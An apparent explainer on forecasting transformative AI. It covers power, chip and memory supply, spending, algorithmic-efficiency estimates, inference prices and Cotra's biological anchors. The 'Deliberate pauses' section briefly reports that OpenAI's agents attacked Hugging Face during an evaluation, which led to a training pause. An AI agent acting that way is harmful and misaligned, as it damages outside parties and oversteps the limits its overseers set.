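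(The delays matter because each training step has to finish before the next can begin. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain point this stops improving the model much.)

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, ten thousand times its estimate for GPT-4. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

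The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per watt by 2030, using 8-bit numbers to double that, and longer runs to spread the work over three times as many days. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

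To estimate the supply, the researchers projected that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and that other uses would take 60. The largest AI company might control a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote 80% of its share to one run. That would give the run about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it would need.

Both sides of that comparison could be wrong by a large factor. The fourfold efficiency gain assumes an improvement of 28% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 55% a year for the 16-bit performance per watt of the fastest Nvidia chips. At that rate the run would need less than 2 gigawatts, but the rate includes one-off gains from Tensor Cores, so 6 gigawatts is the safer planning figure. But compute may be growing faster than the fourfold a year assumed in the study, since Epoch AI now estimates fivefold. Over six years from Llama 3.1, fivefold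 growth leads to about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, which exceeds the study's estimate of what a single campus could support.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the largest computer clusters and found that their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected that the leading cluster would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts by June 2030. Epoch AI thought companies could probably find the chips and the money. However, they might have to spread training over several locations, because no industrial site has ever used 9 gigawatts.

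So far, AI companies have found power at least as quickly as the 2024 study assumed. The study started from 3 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and projected growth of 47% a year, which would have brought the total to about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The Decoder reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

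### Chips and memory run short

In 2024 and 2025, power was the most common obstacle to building more AI capacity. CNAS reports that by May 2026 the supply of chips had become the tightest limit. Almost all advanced AI chips come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It ran its most advanced AI production lines at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and has run them near or above 100% since the end of that year, partly by delaying maintenance. TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce, and customers have booked its next production process through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

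Memory is just as scarce. AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that deliver data very quickly. Each gigabyte takes three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in large quantities, and they are wary of building too much capacity because gluts since the 1990s have bankrupted or pushed out most of the more than 20 significant memory makers. The survivors cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, so they had too little capacity when AI companies needed more. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

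AI companies have been able to get around such limits by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but how much longer they can do so depends on the component. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They used only about 12% of advanced *logic*, the silicon that does the arithmetic. Further growth in memory and packaging therefore has to come from new factories. AI companies could in principle take a larger share of logic, but phone makers hold long-term contracts and TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple.

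Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and faster chips account for about 1.6-fold of that, so the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, AI chips would go from 12% of logic production to all of it in under five years if production stayed fixed and each chip used the same amount of silicon. TSMC is expanding, which would lengthen that time, but newer designs such as Blackwell would shorten it because they join two large pieces of silicon in one chip.

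### Money and construction time

Growth in computing power sold equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 therefore implies that spending on AI chips rises about 1.7-fold a year. The largest buyers' accounts show a similar rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled in the three years or so since GPT-4's release, which is roughly 1.6-fold a year.

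CNAS puts planned capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion for 2026, most of it for AI. If that total rose 1.7-fold a year, it would reach nearly $6 trillion in 2030. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap, but lenders and shareholders will want evidence that AI earns enough to pay them back.

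AI developers are expanding faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. They can grow this fast because each still uses a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 11% of a global stock of 15 million. As its share rises, its growth will have to slow towards that of total production.

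Edelman and Ho argue that spending will slow well before money runs out. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), they point out that larger investments take longer to produce a model that earns anything:

| Investment in compute | What the developer must wait for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About 6 months |
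| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in a project's size adds about a year to its construction. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. If they instead grow tenfold and wait for the results before deciding whether to continue, longer construction means longer waits between decisions. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in September 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the delays, they expect this around 2035, or average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

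The argument assumes that investors will wait for revenue, but they might not. A benchmark that predicted commercial value well could persuade them to invest sooner. Construction can also go faster than usual, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Edelman and Ho concede that each tenfold increase might add only four months. The first year of evidence hasn't shown a slowdown at the leading developers, since OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold growth Edelman and Ho started from. But that spending reflects decisions made before their forecast, and in 2026 chip factories have become the limit, as their table would suggest for very large investments.

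Training runs can grow faster than a developer's total compute for a while if the developer gives them a larger share of it. Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain fivefold growth for one or two more years. Once the share can't rise further, slower hardware growth would slow the growth of training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that in some cases AI systems would then master long tasks years later than they would without the slowdown.

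### Deliberate pauses

Developers with chips and money can also choose not to train. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its September post *Path to Astra* adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which would not train its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

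Pauses this short have little effect on a long-run forecast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that loses two weeks falls about 6% below the trend. By 17 November Epoch AI had published tests of a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had at least resumed running some of its most capable models for outside use.

The effect of a longer pause would depend on whether chip makers lost orders. If every developer stopped training for a year but kept buying chips, the installed stock would still grow about 2.6-fold, and the first runs after the pause could use it to make up some of the lost growth in training compute. If developers also cancelled their orders, chip makers would invest less and the effect would outlast the pause. Memory makers' cuts in 2023 and 2024 contributed to the shortage of 2026, and a pause that frightened investors could cause a similar delay.

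### When one run would need every chip

Fivefold annual growth in the largest training run can't continue indefinitely if the world's computing capacity grows more slowly. Suppose the largest run uses 2% of world capacity today. Nobody knows the true share, but the assumption gives a believable size: 2% of the January 2026 stock, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, performs about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a little under twice the estimate for Grok 4. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, then after *t* years:

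share of world capacity = 2% × (5 ÷ 2.5)^*t*

The share doubles every year and reaches 100% after about 5.6 years. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year instead, the share rises by about half each year and reaches 100% after 9.4 years. The shorter time fits current sales better because the stock's growth rate is falling towards 2.5-fold a year.

Training runs would reach the limit sooner than this, because no developer could take every chip in the world. If one run could use at most 26% of capacity, the share Epoch AI assumed for power, the largest run would reach that share in 3.7 years if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and in 6.2 years if it grew 3.3-fold. The starting share matters less, since starting at 1% adds one year in the slower case and 1.7 years in the faster.

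The formula leaves out run length, which matters much more. Training compute has grown partly because developers run their chips for longer, which doesn't require a larger share of the world's chips at any one time. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of leading training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year since GPT-4. If we use that number instead of five, and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would need every chip after 11 years. At Epoch AI's lower estimate of 2.4-fold, the largest run's share of chips wouldn't rise at all, but training compute would stop growing fivefold a year once runs stopped getting longer. Under either estimate, a forecaster who projects fivefold growth into the mid-2030s therefore has to explain where the extra chips will come from.

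## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Developers who can't get more chips can still train better models if they find methods that need less compute. To measure how fast methods improve, researchers choose a level of performance, find the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it by each date, and fit a line to the logarithms of those amounts. For example, if the smallest amount fell from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP over two years, it fell about 3.2-fold a year.

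### From image recognition to language

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported that the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy had halved every 16 months. They used only this one target and looked for later models that matched it with less training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives Hernandez and Brown's result as a 44-fold reduction between 2012 and 2019, which would bring the requirement down to about 10^16 FLOP. This reduction works out at 1.7-fold a year, a rate that Ajeya Cotra drew on for her 2020 forecast.

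The 44-fold saving is in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an old target that is easy to test against. The best image classifiers of 2019 were far more accurate, and we cannot infer from this saving how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to match them.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended the idea to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers fitted one formula to all the models, relating a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and amount of training text. The formula assumes that as methods improve, the amount of each needed for a given error falls exponentially. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, which summarizes the study, reports that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which forecasters usually round to threefold.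 Over the whole period, the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold, a little over four orders of magnitude. Training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude, so Epoch AI concluded that extra compute had contributed more than better methods.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, describes a serious weakness in it. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than the study's estimate. But in 2025, he and two colleagues also estimated a rate of threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2- to 40-fold.

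### Estimates from benchmark scores

Prediction error measures how well a model guesses the next word. Most forecasters care more about whether it can solve problems, but a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

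capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing anything else, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate *k*, the researchers needed groups of models that shared a training recipe but differed in compute. They had enough data for only three groups, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to raise the natural logarithm of compute by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77, or multiply compute by about six. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

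The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The annual reduction is fourfold if *k* comes from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold if it comes from Llama 3.1 alone. The second figure is higher because compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1- to 50-fold a year, where 1-fold means no progress.

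They also tried selecting models by the quality of their methods instead of their capability, which raised the central estimate to ninefold. The two selections measure slightly different things, because a model can be unusually efficient without being among the most capable.

None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The omission may be large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding by Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. They estimated that early reasoning models improved efficiency roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests.

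### Catching up and going first

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher returned to the simplest procedure. He scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them.

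The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted most fell almost 60-fold. One line fell only about twofold a year, while another fell about 30,000-fold. One cause of this spread is that an inefficient model can set the starting point. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a certain score, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute, a drop too large to come from a week of better methods. However, when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold.

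Scher uses *catch-up* progress to mean how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls after someone first reaches it. *Frontier* progress is how much better methods add to what the best-funded developers can achieve. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but they have to estimate frontier progress by extrapolating from smaller models, because it depends on how old methods would have performed with today's budgets and nobody trains old designs at that scale.

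Developers who follow a leader know the result is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's output. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% as much training compute, a 33-fold reduction. The usual accounting leaves BERT's training compute out of DistilBERT's total, even though DistilBERT depended on BERT. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no better model to imitate.

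For this reason Ho and colleagues dropped models they knew had been distilled. Scher kept them, arguing that developers who catch up in the future will also have stronger models to learn from. A government that wants to know when a small company could reproduce today's best model should include distillation, while someone projecting the next record should leave it out.

Reasoning models complicate both measures. Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, a smaller Qwen3 model outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, an 11-fold reduction. But the newer model reasons at length and generated about seven times as many tokens on the tests. Scher roughly estimated that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from using compute to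 answer questions instead of to train the model, which doesn't save compute for a company that has to answer millions of questions.

### How much of it is better data?

Ho points out that high rates of algorithmic progress look odd when actual models are compared. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, should have been about a million times as efficient as those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs are fairly similar.

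In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more and generate a growing amount with other models, to teach skills that people value. Millidge thinks Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 and on the changing patterns of internet spam. Hardly anyone wants a model for that, so no benchmark tests it. Qwen3 looks more efficient partly because its developers spent less compute on teaching it such things.

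The reduction in compute is real for anyone who wants the skills that benchmarks cover. It is a less reliable guide for a forecaster whose threshold is transformative AI, because developers can choose data to suit a known test much more easily than to suit work that has no test. Ho makes a small downward adjustment for models trained to do well on benchmarks. The adjustment is small because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

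Better data can't easily explain all of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, because researchers tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on generated text from some of the studies that found the fastest rates.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold saving. They started with a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. Even with the addition of innovations measured by other researchers, the total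 saving for small models stayed under 100-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the version of the results that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The gain from a second change also grew with scale. Developers following a 2020 scaling law had put too much of their extra compute into bigger models and too little into training text. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, was to increase both in equal proportion.

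Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold saving relative to an LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction another 3.7-fold, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Two ideas, combined with a great deal of compute, could therefore account for most of what earlier studies had recorded as steady invention.

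Projections of algorithmic efficiency should account for how fast a developer's compute grows and which reference model is used. Between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, compute rose 30-fold and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose about fourfold. If that relationship held at every scale, a developer whose compute grew fivefold a year would see its efficiency relative to the LSTM about double each year, even without new ideas. If compute grew only 2.4-fold a year, the gain would be 1.4-fold. Neither developer's efficiency would change if it were measured against an early transformer instead.

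The evidence for the largest scales is thin. The experiments went up to about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated by at least five orders of magnitude. The estimate has also changed a lot already. Epoch AI's account of an earlier version gives a total of more than 20,000-fold. Scale also can't explain why models kept improving in 2025 even though training compute grew slowly. Ho thinks better data is a more likely reason.

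*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as conclusively established, which seems too strong for experiments of this size, but it gives a useful formula for what would follow. The standard assumption is that capability *C* is the quality of algorithms *A* multiplied by training compute *T*:

*C* = *A* × *T*

A hundredfold improvement in algorithms is then worth as much as a hundred times more compute. An extreme alternative is

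*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until developers have more compute to use them with, even if automated researchers are finding those algorithms very quickly. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the same data. Developers may have produced algorithms that work best at large scale *because* they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms of a different kind.

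### Why falling prices are a different measure

News reports quote the price of using AI more often than the compute needed for training, and by most estimates the price has fallen faster. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, Stanford's AI Index found that the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

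The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, and newer models often generate far more of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used, and tracks the cheapest models at each level of performance. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

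They then tried to isolate the part that came from better algorithms. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters), so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers divided the price decline for open-weight models by the fall in hardware prices. Using open-weight models removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. For example, if open-weight prices fell fourfold in a year and hardware became 1.3 times cheaper, algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about three, which is roughly what they found.

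How fast prices fell depended heavily on the difficulty of the target. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the price of scores in the top band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scores in the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. Developers may have more ways left to cut costs at a level of performance that models have only recently reached. They may also have been charging more for that performance.

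Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, published in autumn 2026, covers a longer period and finds a faster decline. David Roodman and Luke Emberson estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games and, like *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens each model used. In one of their examples, cited in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* by the Portuguese technology site Pplware, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question.

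Roodman and Emberson found that costs fall 66% a quarter when models first reach a given level of performance, but 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, costs would fall 75-fold at the first rate and about fivefold at the second. The decline may slow because the first company to offer a new ability can charge a premium until competitors arrive, though Roodman and Emberson didn't test this explanation.

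Treating the whole 13-fold decline as algorithmic progress would therefore count cheaper chips and lost premiums as better methods. Prices can also understate progress. When chips are scarce, providers may charge more even as their models become more efficient. A method that makes training cheaper without making the finished model smaller or faster may not affect the price of using the model. A reasoning model, like the Qwen3 model in Scher's comparison, can need much less training than its predecessor yet cost more to run.

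Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured improvement over time was associated with higher spending on answers. Forecasters need these price series to estimate when AI will be cheap enough to replace a worker, but multiplying training compute by them would be a mistake.

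### What to enter in a forecast

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets three similar figures side by side: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the threefold rate from *The Price of Progress*. The match is weaker support than it looks, since the first refers to training compute and the third to the cost of running models. The estimates that do concern training are much further apart, and the gap grows quickly over time:

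| Estimate | What it measures | Reduction per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7× | 15× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Prediction error of language models, pre-training only | 3× | 243× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark performance of the most capable models, without distillation | 6× | 7,776× |
| Scher, median | Catching up, with distillation | 16× | About 1 million× |
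| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, with distillation | 60× | About 780 million× |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises 3,125-fold over the same five years. Hardware and spending then account for most of the growth in effective compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, while better methods account for most of it if efficiency improves sixfold. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, a tenfold error in forecasting the supply of chips would hardly matter.

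The catch-up rates are too high for projecting the most capable models, because the leading developer has nobody to copy. If the compute series covers mainly pre-training, three- to sixfold a year is a reasonable central estimate. The range around it should run from below twofold, in case Whitfill's objection is right, to well above tenfold. Ho's guess for all training compute, including post-training, is tenfold with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next. A forecaster who uses Ho's estimate should also count post-training compute, or improvements that came from more compute may be mistaken for gains in efficiency.

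The efficiency rate should come from the same kind of measurement as the threshold for transformative AI. The threefold estimate fits a forecast that sets this threshold at a certain prediction error, and the sixfold estimate fits one that relies on benchmark scores. A simulation also shouldn't draw compute growth and efficiency growth independently, because if Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, efficiency will improve more slowly in the futures where chips are scarce.

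## Turning effective compute into a date

A forecaster who knows how fast effective compute is growing can calculate a date if she also knows how much of it transformative AI needs:

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available today) ÷ log(growth per year)

Spending, chips and algorithms determine how fast effective compute grows. The compute needed to train a transformative model is much harder to estimate, because nobody has trained one yet.

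The best-known estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, written at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. She defined a transformative model as a single model that, run in many copies, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her specific numbers were "very much in flux".

### Six biological anchors

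Evolution has produced general intelligence, so Cotra used the computation behind the human brain as a guide to how much a developer would need. That computation could include only what one child's brain does as it grows up, or what every nervous system that ever lived has done. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the six estimates she used, which she called biological anchors, and the weight she gave each one. All six assume the methods of 2020.

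| Anchor | What the developer has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
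| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. Spreading 10^41 FLOP over that many creatures and several hundred million years gives each creature a few thousand operations per second.

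The lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP before adjustment. Cotra thought this was too low. Machines usually perform worse than their natural counterparts, and a requirement that small would imply that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative. She raised the figure tenfold and gave the anchor the smallest weight of any anchor.

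The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from how much computation the brain does each second and ask how long a model working at that rate would have to train:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A *subjective second* is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For text, that much data is three or four words. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. Bigger models need more training examples, and she used machine-learning experiments and theory to estimate how many. With round numbers for illustration, a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 10^13 examples of 1,000 subjective seconds each would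 take 10^32 FLOP to train.

Cotra called the length of an example the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The result is clear almost at once if the model predicts the next word, but might take months if it runs a company. Cotra considered the effective horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and according to Karnofsky, it was also the part her technical reviewers disputed most. Some of them thought short horizons would be enough because developers can break long tasks into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence for any unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without being trained on the task of writing complete essays.

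If we add up the anchors' weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, the total reaches 30% after the genome anchor and 60% after the medium-horizon one. The 50% point therefore falls inside the medium-horizon anchor, a little above its centre, at about 10^35 FLOP.

### When could a developer afford it?

Cotra estimated the available compute from trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold,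 and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a cap that varied by anchor.

The first of these assumptions has held up well. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* considered $1 billion too high for 2025, but Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls that Cotra's forecast for the size of the largest model of 2025 was almost exactly right.

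We can roughly reproduce her result. We take Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the size of the largest run of 2025. If efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, methods were four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, so that run was worth 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. From 2025 to 2040, spending grows 1.41-fold a year, and computation per dollar and efficiency each grow 1.32-fold, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. By 2040 a developer can afford about 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms. If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year and reaches 10^35 FLOP in 2047.

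Cotra's median was 2052, probably in part because her caps slow the growth in efficiency. She rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She calculated that the chance of transformative AI being affordable was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her probabilities for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive assumptions.

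The 8% for 2030 is somewhat suspect because most of it seems to come from the lifetime anchor, which Cotra trusted least. On the rough calculation above, a developer in 2030 can afford about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is enough for that anchor's median but far below the medians of all the others.

### How much does the growth rate matter?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the forecast as an attempt to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of the anchors. By his account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data show growth of 10.7-fold a year. The table adds the 2.5-fold rate from Cotra's post-2025 trends.

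| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Shift in the date if the requirement changes tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 30.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.6× | 21.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 10.7× | 11.7 years | 1.0 year |

This is why Alexander thinks the argument over anchors mattered less than the growth rate. Raising the annual growth factor from 3.6 to 10.7 makes the projected date ten years earlier. At the slower rate, the same shift would require cutting the compute requirement by more than five orders of magnitude.

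He slightly overstates his case when he adds that the choice of horizon hardly matters. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes nine years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and almost five at 10.7-fold.

Errors in growth rates also compound, while an error in the compute requirement stays the same size. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year when it improves threefold underestimates efficiency by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,300 after ten.

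### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI later proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate the compute requirement without relying on biology. If a language model imitates human writing so well that an ideal judge would have to read an entire scientific paper to tell whether a person or the model wrote it, the model could presumably write such a paper. The part of the model's error that better training could remove determines how much evidence the judge gets from each token, and a scaling law gives the compute needed to reduce that error.

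Suppose each token gives 0.01 units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms. The judge needs about 2.3 units to reach odds of ten to one, so she has to read 230 tokens. To make her read 23,000, the developer has to cut the removable error a hundredfold. If that error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, this takes about 2 × 10^13 times as much compute, or 10^10 times as much if the power is −0.2.

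These figures are invented, but real estimates are also sensitive to the exponent, which researchers fit to models far smaller than the one they are asking about. Here, a small change in the exponent changes the compute requirement by more than three orders of magnitude. The result also works better as an upper limit than as a best guess, because an AI system might do excellent research without imitating human prose that closely.

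### From one threshold to a range

In Cotra's calculation, nothing changes until a developer can afford the required compute, and then transformative AI becomes possible. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of "takeoff speeds", AI instead automates a growing share of the tasks that people did in 2020, with each task weighted by what people earned for doing it. Davidson counts a task as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it over to AI within a year of making that a priority.

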